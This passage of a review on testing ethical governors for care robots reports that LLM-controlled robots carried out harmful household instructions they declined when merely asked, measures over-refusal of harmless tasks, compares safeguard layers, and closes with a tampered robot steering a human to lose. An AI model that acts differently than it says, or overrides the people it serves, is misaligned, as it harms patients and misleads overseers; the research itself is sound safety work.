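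In a separate demonstration, the team tried one of the nine rules on ARI, a humanoid robot. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed, as the rule required. The same rule requires a one-minute rest before the next exercise, but the prototype did not implement timed obligations. So it also could not have carried out the mealtime rule that gives the robot five minutes to wake a sleeping patient before it alerts a nurse.

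### Why the perfect score does not validate the rules

The expected answer in each test came from the test's conditions and the meaning of the nine rules. Agreement with those answers in 750 tests is good evidence that the team translated the rules into software correctly. The tests don't check whether the rules themselves are right, because a bad rule would make the expected answer and the software's answer wrong in the same way.

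The exercise rule is a good example. In the team's encoding, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. This is what happens after a patient stops exercising:

| Repetitions | Already encouraged? | Physical problem from the exercise? | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Either | No | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Complete | Either | Yes | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
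| Too few | No | Yes | Encourages the patient |
| Too few | Yes | No | Asks the patient how to proceed |
| Too few | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

The robot would encourage a patient who had stopped early because of pain, and would offer another exercise to one who had finished in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell low motivation from a physical problem before interrupting the session. They add that the robot's ordinary control software should deal with severe problems. A physiotherapist might reasonably want the robot to respond to any pain first, and the 750 matching answers are not evidence for either view.

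Another rule appears to contain a mistake. It applies when a patient who wants privacy is ready to start in a room that is too warm. The robot should ask permission to keep the door open, but do nothing if "permission was not asked". Read literally, the robot may ask only if it has already asked, so the session never starts. This could be a misprint in the published table. But if the software uses the same wording, every test of that clause would still pass, because the expected answer would also be to do nothing.

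The perfect score does support a statistical statement. If *p* is the chance that a test reveals a mismatch and the tests are independent, the chance of 750 clean results is (1 − *p*)⁷⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/750) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

The bound applies to mismatches between the software and its rules in situations drawn at random in the same way as the tests. It does not carry over to a ward, where conditions occur in different proportions and the robot detects them through sensors that can be wrong. Situations on a ward are also not independent, since many involve the same few patients.

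The 0.4% figure is an average over everything the tests covered. If only 12 tests reached a particular clause and all 12 passed, the upper bound on that clause's failure rate is about 22%. Reporting how many tests reached each clause would show where the evidence is thin.

### Simulated residents who refuse medicine or stay in the bathroom

Some governors can deliberately break a rule for someone's benefit, as a nurse might ignore "do not disturb" after hearing a fall. This is called pro-social rule bending. In two simulations of care at home, one such governor checks each possible action against its rules, scores the effect on values such as autonomy and wellbeing, and looks up what experts advised in similar cases. It breaks a rule only if the experts' advice supports doing so and the result fits its "character", a set of numbers that determine how much it favours each value.

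*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) describes a robot that follows an elderly resident around a home. The resident tells it not to follow them into the bathroom. Bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The study compares a governor that can bend its rules with one that always obeys them and a utilitarian one that adds up scores.

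The rule-following, utilitarian and rule-bending robots all stayed outside the bathroom during an ordinary visit. When the resident never came out, the rule-following robot waited indefinitely, the utilitarian one entered after a long delay, and the rule-bending one entered at about 15 minutes. The rule-bending robot entered sooner if the resident had a history of injury in the bathroom. When the battery was nearly flat, the utilitarian robot left to recharge, while the rule-bending one stayed near the resident for as long as it could. In the remaining case, the resident was fine but took 20 minutes. The rule-bending robot entered anyway, while the other two correctly stayed out.

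This kind of needless entry might be common in practice. If visit lengths follow a normal distribution, a robot that enters once a visit runs one standard deviation past the average would intrude on about 16% of ordinary visits. Five hand-picked cases can show that the error is possible but not how often it would occur.

The comparison also favours rule bending because the designers deliberately gave the rule-following robot an incomplete rule set, with no time limit on the instruction to stay out. Adding an exception such as "unless the resident has been inside for 15 minutes" would produce much the same behaviour as rule bending and would be easier to verify. The robot also couldn't knock first, as a person would, because it could only wait, enter or go and charge.

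*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulation in which a robot reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but never takes the dose. The robot can remind them again, record the refusal for later review, or alert a care worker at once. The six cases combined low, medium or high medical importance with either zero or two missed doses, and Ramanayake and Nallur ran each case with four characters.

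Character made no difference when the stakes were high. All four robots alerted the care worker immediately if the medicine was as important as insulin, or if it was of medium importance, like blood-pressure tablets, and the resident had already missed two doses. They differed over something like a painkiller:

| Character | No earlier doses missed | Two doses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding |
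| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Records the refusal after two more reminders | Records it after one more reminder |
| Moderate on both values and on risk | Records the refusal after two more reminders | Keeps reminding |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds again, then alerts the care worker | Alerts the care worker at once |

The cautious robot that favours autonomy pestered the resident with reminders, partly because of the scores that Ramanayake and Nallur chose for the simulation. An alert to the care worker scores −0.7 for autonomy, while each further reminder scores −0.1 times the number of reminders so far. A reminder therefore counts as equally intrusive only when that number reaches seven, but a resident might find the reminders as intrusive as an alert well before then.

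Two ethicists rated the 24 results from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of their 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the moderate robot's repeated reminders about the painkiller after two missed doses. Their ratings matched for only 12 of the 24 results.

Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so a high rating does not necessarily mean that the robot did the right thing for the resident. In the case with two missed doses of the medium-importance medicine, all four robots did the same thing. One ethicist still gave the two autonomy-minded robots 3, the moderate one 4 and the wellbeing-minded one 5, explaining that the autonomy-minded robots should have shown more respect for autonomy, even against expert advice. Such a rating partly measures whether a robot behaves as people would expect from its settings,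 and whoever chooses those settings still has to justify them to the resident.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection tests what a governor does when a microphone slips or a network call fails, which a simulation with perfect sensors can't show. The tester deliberately corrupts a reading or an action and observes the result. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) describes software that adds noise to a robot's laser scans or drops a chosen percentage of them. As the faults increased, the robot's estimate of its own position got worse.

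*Failing Gracefully* (2026) includes gradual faults, such as a sensor whose readings drift, and temporary faults that repair themselves. *BT-Agent* (2026) adds false reports of success, such as a report that the robot has arrived even though it has the wrong viewpoint.

These tools are mostly used for manipulation and navigation, but similar faults would also tell us something useful about a clinical governor. The table shows how these faults apply to designs from earlier sections.

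| Injected fault | Likely effect | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| The microphone reads 6 decibels too low after it has measured the patient's normal voice | A yelling rule set to fire at 70 decibels fires only at 76 | How much drift the governor tolerates before it misses shouting |
| The seat sensor stays on "occupied" | The governor never registers that the patient has left | Whether another sensor reveals the fault |
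| The microphone loses part of the patient's speech | The governor treats the gaps as silence | How many needless interventions follow |
| The phone system reports a call to support that never went through | The robot stops trying to get help | Whether the robot waits for a person to answer |

To attribute a result to a fault, testers need a matching run without it. *Alpha* (2026) pairs runs by random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events, and inserts faults without changing the robot's controller. *EAST* (2026) specifies each test by the type of safety problem, the kind of fault, its settings and its seeds, so that others can repeat it. Matching is especially important for Shim and Arkin's governor because it selects some of its words and gestures at random. Without a fixed seed, a tester could mistake a different random choice for an effect of the fault.

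### Rule layers over learned controllers

The governors in earlier sections supervise people or conventional control software. Many newer robots take their plans from a language model, which may produce actions that no engineer anticipated. Nakao and Takemoto measured how such models behave without a rule layer. Across 72 models released up to April 2026, the average rate of ethical violations on harmful instructions was 54.4%, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced violations among the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

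Newer models can still carry out harmful instructions when they control a robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm and three harmful household tasks, such as putting loose vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl. The model refused none of the 15 attempts. It completed the harm in four and failed in the other 11 through clumsiness. Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each attempt and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the true rate of declining could be as low as 80%, and the check has not yet run inside a live control loop. Even so, a developer can't establish that a robot is safe by asking its language model what it would do, so tests have to examine the actions that reach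 the motors.

Planners can miss unstated norms, which is another reason to write rules down. In *NormAct* (2026), three planners achieved the ordinary goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant unspoken social norm in only 24.7%. They complied much more often when the prompt stated the rule.

Explicit rules help only if they refer to the right facts. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and an action to enforce. *RoboSafe* (2025) compares this kind of fixed, hand-written rule with checks that a language model writes while the robot is working. Obi and colleagues compare their system, SafeGate, with two older constraint-based safeguards and with GPT-4o alone as a judge.

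| Test | Safeguard | Unsafe tasks let through | Safe tasks allowed or completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboSafe*, simulated household | None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| | Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| | Language model as judge (ThinkSafe) | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| | Checks written during the task (RoboSafe) | 4.8% | 89.0% |
| Obi and colleagues, 230 written commands | Constraints (RoboGuard) | 39.0% | 74.7% |
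| | Constraints (SELP) | 26.0% | 85.5% |
| | Language model as judge (GPT-4o) | 0% | 51.8% |
| | Hazard analysis and fixed decision rules (SafeGate) | 0% | 92.8% |

The fixed rules rarely blocked safe tasks, but they missed most of the unsafe ones. For example, a command to turn on a microwave is harmless unless there is a fork inside, and a rule that refers only to the command treats both cases the same. A language model used as a judge caught far more unsafe tasks but also blocked many safe ones.

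RoboSafe gets better results, but its language model writes the checks as situations arise, so engineers can't test them in advance with the logical analysis and model checking described in earlier sections. It also produced a safe plan in only 36.7% of tasks where the hazard depends on the order of events, such as leaving a stove on, compared with 10.0% for robots with no safeguard.

SafeGate makes its final decision using fixed rules, but a language model identifies the hazards first. If the model misses one, SafeGate authorises the task by default. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands. This would be a serious weakness in a clinic, where "bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom" may be safe or dangerous depending on the bottle and the person.

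Translating written rules into checks introduces its own errors. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn laboratory safety rules into checks on a robot's actions. In simulation, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with checks translated by an untrained version of the model to 23.8% with the trained one, and needless interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. These improvements reflect better translation, not the benefit of having rules at all. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the best version reproduced the expert's condition exactly only 23.1% of the time.

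Even a correctly translated rule can be applied in more than one way. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which places legal rules with exceptions over a learned planner, points out that a ban on entering an area could apply to an object's centre or its whole outline, and to separate moments or the entire path. If a care robot is told to stay out of the bathroom, the oracle has to specify whether an arm through the doorway breaks the rule.

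Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, rely on a learned classifier to spot unethical tasks. It reads a written description of a task, estimates the probability that the task is unsafe and feeds this into a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × probability unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance.

If the score reaches a threshold, the robot moves to a safe pose. The classifier correctly identified 1,173 acceptable descriptions and 866 problematic ones, but it wrongly flagged 324 acceptable descriptions and missed 419 problematic ones. Its accuracy was 73%, but its sensitivity was only 67% (866 of 1,285), so it missed about a third of the problematic descriptions. During training, its error rose on new descriptions while falling on familiar ones, a sign of overfitting.

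The formula handles doubt less well than it appears to. Its uncertainty term is largest when the classifier is unsure and its variance term is largest when the classifier is sure, so they largely cancel out. With two classes, the terms together always add between 0.05 and 0.1 to the score, so the governor's response depends almost entirely on the classifier's probability. The descriptions came from a general collection of everyday moral judgements, so the results don't show whether a robot would notice the same problem through a camera.

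### From simulated patients to real ones

The simulated people in these studies are much simpler than real patients. The resident in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation refuses the medicine whatever the robot does, so the simulation can't show whether a third reminder would persuade or anger someone. The resident also has no reason for refusing, such as nausea or having already taken the dose. Ramanayake and Nallur say they simplified the situation to illustrate an idea and did not intend the system for real use.

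Dennis and colleagues' governor saved both people about three times as often in simulation as in the earlier runs with physical robots. Tests with healthy volunteers can also mislead. Patients rated Wilson and colleagues' medication-sorting robot much lower than students did. None of the care simulations above compared its simulated residents with recordings of real ones, so it is unknown how far those governors' results would differ in real care.

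Part of the gap between simulated and real error rates comes from the mix of situations, and testers can estimate its effect. In a hypothetical example, a governor errs in 1% of ordinary moments and in 20% of moments when two people talk at once. If speech overlaps in 5% of the simulated moments, the overall error rate is about 2%. If it overlaps in 40% of moments with real patients, the same governor's error rate is 8.6%. Testers could measure the real proportions in a silent trial and reweight their simulation results to match.

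Reweighting works only for situations that the scenarios already include. If no simulated patient talks back to the robot, pretends to have taken a pill or turns the robot to face the wall, the tests produce no results for those behaviors to reweight.

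## Reviews by experts and judgements by patients, carers and the public

A test can show that a governor follows its rule about yelling, but not that a robot ought to tell a man with Parkinson's disease to calm down. Before the robot works with patients, the main evidence on whether its rules are right comes from people's judgements. Clinicians can say whether a rule suits the disease, and patients and carers can say what it would be like to live with. Researchers collect these judgements through expert reviews, interviews about videos, focus groups and surveys. None of these methods exposes a patient to the robot's mistakes, and any of them can reveal a bad rule before engineers spend months verifying it.

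### An occupational therapist reviews the rules

Shim and Arkin had an expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease review the rules of their intervening governor, and they revised the design in response. They quote three of the expert's comments.

| Expert's comment | What the published design does | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety should come before every other rule | Ranks the safety rule first | The history filter may still block a second spoken warning |
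| Interventions should not blame patients | Asks whether an angry patient is upset, or suggests calming down | Yelling, foul language and interrupting still count as the patient's violations |
| Diagnoses and personal information should inform the rules | Uses medical history to build the list of risks for the safety rule | The other five rules take no account of the diagnosis |

The comment about blame relates to where the rules came from. Under the substance-abuse manual behind the anger rules, staff should name the inappropriate behaviour, state that it is not allowed and explain the consequences if it continues. The robot's published lines are much gentler. Shim and Arkin call this source an "OT manual", short for outpatient treatment, but OT is also the usual abbreviation for occupational therapy, so a reviewer who is an occupational therapist could easily assume that the rules came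 from a manual in her own field.

The comment about diagnoses would have mattered most for the rule against being too quiet, which still makes no allowance for a Parkinsonian voice.

Experts can also approve a design that patients later dislike. While planning their medication-sorting robot, Wilson and colleagues showed four occupational therapists a video of two actors sorting pills, along with a detailed analysis of the task. The therapists, who all had experience with Parkinson's, found the analysis complete and suggested practical changes to the set-up. For example, they said people would pour the pills into a bowl to stop them rolling off the table. Yet most of the patients who later tried the robot rated it badly, partly because it did not fit their varied routines at home.

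### Nine older people watch the robot intervene

In 2017 Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati published a study of how older people judged the governor's interventions. *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, a review by Meia Chita-Tegmark and Matthias Scheutz, describes its method and results. Scheutz collaborated on the project at Tufts. Actors played a patient and a caregiver in four scenes: an angry outburst, withdrawal, leaving the session and a safety risk. A Nao robot intervened in each. Nine older people watched videos of the scenes and answered a standard set of open-ended questions. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they were aged 60 or over, and the questions covered the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate.

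In *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, Torres (2017) describes a robot that says, "I understand. Let's calm down a little bit!" when a patient gets loudly frustrated with a pill bottle that won't open. When a patient walks out, it waves its hands and asks the patient to come back.

Participants thought the safety intervention was appropriate and essential. They reacted badly to the other three, in which the robot sounded judgemental, commanding and critical of the patient. One said that if the robot "told me to 'please calm down,' I'd smack him." Participants also worried about privacy and asked whether both the patient and the caregiver would consent to having the robot there.

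The occupational therapist had warned about blame two years earlier, and the designers had revised the robot's words, but older people still felt that the robot was blaming the patient. Better wording alone may not solve this, because in all four videos the robot spoke to the patient and the rules concerned only the patient's behaviour. Even when it was polite, the robot therefore presented the patient as the problem.

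Participants suggested that the robot instead alert the caregiver discreetly and let them deal with the situation. This would spare the patient a public correction, but it wouldn't help if the caregiver was causing the distress. The suggestion also conflicts with the scoring in Ramanayake and Nallur's medication-reminder simulation, where alerting a care worker counts as a much greater intrusion on the resident's autonomy than a first reminder. This may be because the caregiver in the videos was already in the room and could see what was happening, whereas the simulated care worker would learn something new about the resident. Designers would need to ask patients about each case.

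Nine interviews can reveal common objections but can't measure how common they are. If one in four older people would raise a particular objection, there is a 92% chance that at least one of nine randomly chosen participants will raise it. For an objection shared by one in 20, the chance is only 37%. Establishing approval is even harder. Even if all nine participants had approved of the safety rule, as many as 28% of older people might still reject it (95% upper bound).

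The sample also departs from the original plan. In 2015, Shim and Arkin intended to show the videos to focus groups of people with Parkinson's and their caregivers, but the project page defines the target population for the 2017 study only by age. Someone who has never had a masked face or a failing voice may not notice that the robot has misread the patient. Nallur's survey of machine ethics lists the governor as evaluated through user studies, a category it associates with tests in actual human environments, but interviews about staged videos are much weaker evidence.

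The actors in the videos also played out real violations for the robot to respond to, so participants were judging what it should do when it has understood the situation correctly. Their answers don't show how they would feel about a robot that told a laughing patient to calm down.

### How people feel about correction by a robot

Objections to being corrected by a robot also came up in a much larger study. ACCOMPANY was a project to develop a robot companion that would help older people live independently in a "smart home", as Draper, Hervé and colleagues explain. Jenkins and Draper (2015) report that it held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 123 participants in total.

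*Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) reports participants' discussion of one scenario close to the governor's rules on yelling and foul language, in which designers have programmed a robot to change an older person's rude behaviour. Opinions varied, but some participants completely rejected using a robot for this. They were responding to a description of a different robot, so the objections in the 2017 study can't all be due to the Nao's tone or choice of words.

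ACCOMPANY's participants also discussed autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They tended to agree that autonomy often took priority over the other values, except for safety in certain cases. This fits the 2017 interviews, in which participants welcomed intervention only for safety reasons. This agreement is the best evidence here for keeping the safety rule and reconsidering the others.

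Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports on pilot interviews in which many older adults and care partners worried that a robot would be patronising. A governor that avoids blame could still let a robot sound patronising. For example, "Let's calm down a little bit!" is friendly, but it is also how someone might speak to a child.

One experiment appears to contradict these findings. In a study by Tahir and colleagues that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz review, a Nao robot listened to pairs of people talking and told them when they were too loud, too quiet or too aggressive, with lines such as "Please calm down." Participants liked getting this feedback, although some felt that the robot interrupted them. But the researchers had asked them to shout and interrupt, so they had no reason to feel ashamed when the robot corrected them. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz doubt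 that people would welcome the same feedback on their real behaviour.

People may also accept a remark from a human that they would reject from a robot. Stoll, Jung and Fussell showed participants videos of a quarrel between roommates in which either a robot or a person used humour to calm things down. Friendly and aggressive humour both seemed less appropriate from the robot, but self-deprecating humour was well received from either. This matters for the rule against being too quiet, because one of the robot's possible responses is an unspecified "appropriate" joke. If a clinician approves a joke by imagining herself telling it, her approval does not show that the joke is appropriate from the robot.

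A robot's words can also change what other people think of the patient. Chita-Tegmark, Akerman and Scheutz asked people to read about a robot that summarised a patient's progress for a health-care provider. Readers saw the patient as more competent, honest and self-disciplined when the robot described the patient's choices and difficulties than when it described how well the patient had complied with treatment. The governor's interventions mostly concern compliance, such as telling the patient to calm down, answer the questions or come back. If those have a similar effect on a caregiver who overhears them, the robot could add to the stigma it was meant to reduce. Reviewers should therefore ask what the caregiver thinks of the patient after an intervention, as well as what the patient thinks of the robot.

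### What caregivers want the robot to do

Some caregivers want the robot to be firm. Moharana and colleagues at UC San Diego used interviews and hands-on workshops to ask spouses and other relatives of people with dementia what kinds of robot would help them. According to Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, these caregivers found it hard to restrict the freedom of someone they loved. They wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. UC San Diego says that caregivers sometimes imagined robots as the "bad guys" who could say no.

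These wishes go further than those of the older people in the 2017 study, who accepted a robot that made the patient follow safety requirements but didn't want one with the authority to judge patients. The illness may explain part of the difference. People with early-stage Parkinson's can usually decide for themselves whether to finish sorting their pills, but someone with advanced dementia may not understand the consequences of skipping a dose. The two groups would also experience the robot differently, since it would relieve the caregivers of an unpleasant job, while an older viewer could easily imagine being the patient it was talking to.

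One caregiver in Moharana and colleagues' study had an idea that would avoid this conflict. She wanted a robot to remind her that her husband's anger came from his dementia and not from any failure in her care. A governor could do this when it detects a raised voice, perhaps through an earpiece or a message on the caregiver's phone. It would then respond to the shouting without criticising the patient. In Parkinson's, it could similarly remind the caregiver to pay attention to the patient's words instead of his face.

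Any signal to the caregiver raises the question of who should receive information from the robot. Jenkins and Draper discuss whether a robot is an extension of the health-care team or a companion that can legitimately withhold information from professionals. A record that the patient shouted three times on Tuesday belongs in the medical notes on the first view but is private on the second.

Adding a rule against caregivers who shout would correct the one-sidedness of the 2015 design, but it would also make the robot a monitor of the caregiver's conduct. A paid caregiver might worry that the recordings would reach her employer. Pettinati and Arkin's later model, which detects insensitive caregivers as well as distressed patients, has the same problem. The 2017 participants' question about consent therefore applies to the caregiver as well as the patient.

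### Surveys about honesty in pill sorting

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran, Arkin and colleagues (2022) asked American adults and ethics experts when deception would be acceptable in two situations, teaching an older adult to sort pills into a container and playing a game with a child. A teacher might, for instance, tell a frustrated learner that he is doing well when half the pills are in the wrong compartments.

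The public gave their own opinions, while the experts worked out what formal ethical theories would recommend. Both sets of answers were mostly conservative about deception in the pill-sorting task, where a mistake could harm the learner. This agreement supports a rule against false reassurance about medication, which the 2015 governor lacks. The respondents' views on minor untruths, such as a robot's claim to "understand" a patient's frustration, are less clear.

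In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues explain how the surveys were designed to separate the factors behind people's answers. Some questions differed only in whether the learner was calm or frustrated. A later survey of the public added a game with an adult, to test whether the other player's age mattered, and a scenario about teaching a child to swim. Designers of ethical governors could use the same method. If people approve of a firm warning to a calm patient but not to a frustrated one, the rule needs an exception for frustrated patients, and the robot needs a way to detect frustration.

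The scenarios involved only humans. Borenstein and colleagues say it is largely an open question whether the answers apply to robots, and the study of humour suggests that some won't. A simple remedy would be to give half the respondents the same scenario with a robot in place of the human teacher.

Surendran, Cruz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* that using survey answers as rules assumes that a good model of human ethical choice is available. But a survey shows what people approve of, which may be a common prejudice. For example, most people might say that a silent patient with a blank face needs cheering up.

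### Must the patient stay until the end?

One of Shim and Arkin's rules has the robot call back a patient who leaves before the session ends. The rule has some basis in therapy, but it conflicts with a patient's right to leave.

Shim and Arkin argue that a patient who walks out may be avoiding something difficult, and that the robot should help such a patient re-engage with the caregiver. Stopping early can also be harmful, since a half-filled pill grid could lead to missed doses. The robot only speaks and gestures, so the patient is free to ignore it.

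Medical ethics offers some support for trying to change a patient's mind. Nallur describes an advisory program that derived its rules from cases in biomedical ethics. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save his life, the program would advise the nurse to try again to persuade him, on the grounds that a patient who has not foreseen the consequences of refusing is not making a fully autonomous decision.

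However, that example differs from the governor's rule in important ways. The antibiotic could be life-saving, while most therapy sessions can safely end early. The program advised a nurse, who could ask the patient for his reasons and could ignore the advice. The governor speaks directly to the patient and has no information about why he got up. A competent adult can normally end a session for any reason, and a robot that waves its arms and calls after him makes this embarrassing, even if it doesn't block the door.

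The therapy texts behind the rule also support it less than one might expect. The rule is credited to two works on rapport by Linda Tickle-Degnen, an occupational therapist and one of the project's collaborators. In Shim and Arkin's summary, these works describe how caregivers can build rapport by being attentive, forming a positive bond and keeping their routines flexible. Nothing in the summary obliges a patient to stay. The paper on the medication-sorting robot, which Tickle-Degnen co-wrote with Wilson and Scheutz, describes respect for a client's choices as part of an overarching goal of occupational therapy and warns that too much assistance can take away a person's dignity and autonomy.

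The strongest objection concerns patients who leave because of the caregiver. Unless the patient's risk list includes shouting by the caregiver, the robot would stay silent while the caregiver shouts and then ask the patient to come back.

The rule's wording is also inconsistent. Its short description refers to patients who should not leave their seats, its longer one refers to leaving the room, and its logical form checks only whether the patient has left the seat. A patient who stands at the window to stretch would therefore break the rule once the time limit passed. The table compares the 2015 rule with one possible revision.

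| Why the patient gets up | 2015 rule, after the time limit | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| To stretch or use the bathroom | Asks the patient to return | Does nothing |
| A step in the task is too hard | Asks the patient to return | Offers help or a break, once |
| The patient wants to stop | Asks the patient to return | Accepts this and tells the caregiver which pills remain unsorted |
| The caregiver has shouted | Asks the patient to return | Does not ask the patient to return |
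| The patient is confused and may fall | Asks the patient to return, and gives a warning if this risk is listed | Alerts the caregiver at once |

A seat sensor can't tell these cases apart, so the full revision would require much better perception. A simpler solution is to let patients decide in advance. Every rule in Shim and Arkin's design has a field that records whether it is active, so staff could turn this one on for patients who ask for it. A patient who knows that he tends to storm out and regret it might want the robot to call him back once, and the robot would then be following his instructions. The rule should be off by default, given its weak basis and the reaction to the 2017 videos.

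Advance instructions work less well for people with dementia. Someone might agree to the rule in January and be distressed by it in June, when he no longer remembers agreeing. Clinicians and relatives would then have to decide how much weight to give his earlier wishes, and review that decision as the disease progresses.

### Approval, benefit and missing voices

People can approve of an intervention that does no good. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz note that the study of humour did not report how well participants thought the jokes had defused the quarrel. Similarly, nine people thought the governor's safety warning was a good idea, but their approval doesn't show that a patient would hear the warning, understand it and stop. People can also benefit from a warning that annoys them, so disapproval doesn't prove harm.

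Designers can still act on negative reactions before they have proof. Leaving out a disliked rule about manners does little harm, because the caregiver can handle a raised voice without a robot. Designers can therefore reasonably drop such a rule after nine critical interviews, but should require much more than nine favourable ones before switching it on. Leaving out the safety rule, however, could mean that nobody notices a dangerous drug. If patients disliked that rule's warning, the designers should change how the robot delivers it and test it again.

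The people most affected are often missing from these studies. For example, the requests for a robot that could say no to people with dementia came from their caregivers. Focus groups can also unintentionally exclude people who speak softly and with long pauses, as they may say very little in a group of six. Researchers could interview them individually, give them the questions beforehand and accept written answers or a choice between pictures.

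Small samples make it hard to tell whether groups really disagree. If 60% of patients and 40% of caregivers approve of a rule, a study would need about 95 patients and 95 caregivers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. ACCOMPANY had 123 participants in all, and they influenced one another's answers within their groups. A survey is needed to find out how many people disagree, though focus groups are a good way to learn why.

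Where people really disagree, users could set some of the rules themselves. Xi and Oehlberg held two exploratory co-design sessions with six older adults on rules for who can get personal information from a social robot. A patient could use such rules to decide whether the robot may tell his daughter that he skipped a dose. This would settle many privacy questions without requiring patients to agree.

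Letting users change the robot's rules does not settle conflicts between users. If a patient tells the robot to keep missed doses private and his daughter tells it to report them, a logic checker can find the contradiction, but someone still has to decide whose rule prevails. A competent patient's rule should normally prevail for information about his own treatment. Even the four academics who reviewed the rehabilitation robot's rules disagreed about whether the consent clause protected autonomy or merely met a legal requirement, which affects whether users should be able to change that clause. The software would also have to check the rules for new conflicts whenever someone changes a setting.

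## Trials with physical robots, from the laboratory to the clinic

People who watch a robot on video can say what they think of its words, but testers need a physical robot, and eventually patients, to find out whether its microphones pick up a soft voice or whether a patient at the table hears its warning. Testers can limit the risk by moving towards the clinic in stages.

| Stage | What happens | New failures it can expose | What to settle before moving on |
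|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory runs | The governed robot works with actors, or with other robots in place of people | Delays, sensor noise, switching back and forth between actions | Whether the robot behaves consistently over many runs and stops on command |
| Hidden operator | A person secretly controls the robot while it talks with patients | Speech that patients can't follow, a manner they dislike | Wording, speed and volume, and which rules to drop |
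| Silent trial | The governor records its decisions in real sessions, but the robot does not act on them | Misread patients, bad thresholds, situations that nobody listed | Error rates for each patient, and final thresholds |
| Supervised trial | The robot acts, and staff can stop it | Distress, ignored warnings, effects on the caregiver | How often staff stop the robot, and why |
| Formal clinical investigation | Researchers compare care with and without the governor under a fixed plan | Lack of benefit, less common harms | Whether routine use is justified, and for whom |

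The hidden-operator stage tests how the robot delivers an intervention, and the silent trial tests the governor's perception and decisions, so the two can run in either order.

No one appears to have published a trial of an ethical governor with patients in routine care. Governors have run on physical robots only in laboratories, mostly with other robots standing in for people. The most similar studies with patients used robots that had no governor, as far as the published descriptions show.

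### Keeping other robots out of a hole

The consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues later model-checked first ran on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) put one governed robot in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual "hole" 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks stood in for people. These could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole, and they drove straight towards it.

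Every half-second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. If it predicted that a robot playing the part of a person would reach the hole, it favoured moves that took the governed robot towards that "person". The "person" robot's obstacle avoidance then made it turn away.

| Robots playing people | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | The governed robot avoided the hole every time |
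| One | Not stated | It saved the other robot every time |
| Two | 33 | It saved one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 |

Winfield's blog post of the same title (2014) explains the 14 complete failures. There was enough time to save one robot, but the governed robot sometimes started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. The team had given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write one. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first.

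Dennis and colleagues' grid model could not have revealed this fault, because a robot that can reach any square in one step loses no time by changing direction. In the laboratory, the robot failed completely in 42% of runs (95% confidence interval roughly 27% to 59%). Making it finish one rescue before it considers another would probably prevent many of these failures. A care robot that re-evaluates its options twice a second could have the same problem if a patient falls while another calls for help, so testers should stage simultaneous demands before involving patients.

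The experiment made perception easy because an external motion-tracking system supplied the positions of all the robots and the team told the governed robot where the hole was. The simulation ran on a laptop. The rescues relied on the other robots turning away when something came close, but a person with dementia might stop, push the robot aside or trip over it. Actors can play some of these reactions, so they are a useful next step after stand-in robots.

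### Protecting the rules from tampering

A later experiment from the same line of work reveals a security problem. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) gave a Nao robot an ethical layer that predicted which of two buttons a second Nao, playing a human, was about to choose. If the choice was wrong, the governed robot pointed to the right one. One very small change to the program made the same robot compete with the "human" for the reward, and another made it steer the "human" towards losing.

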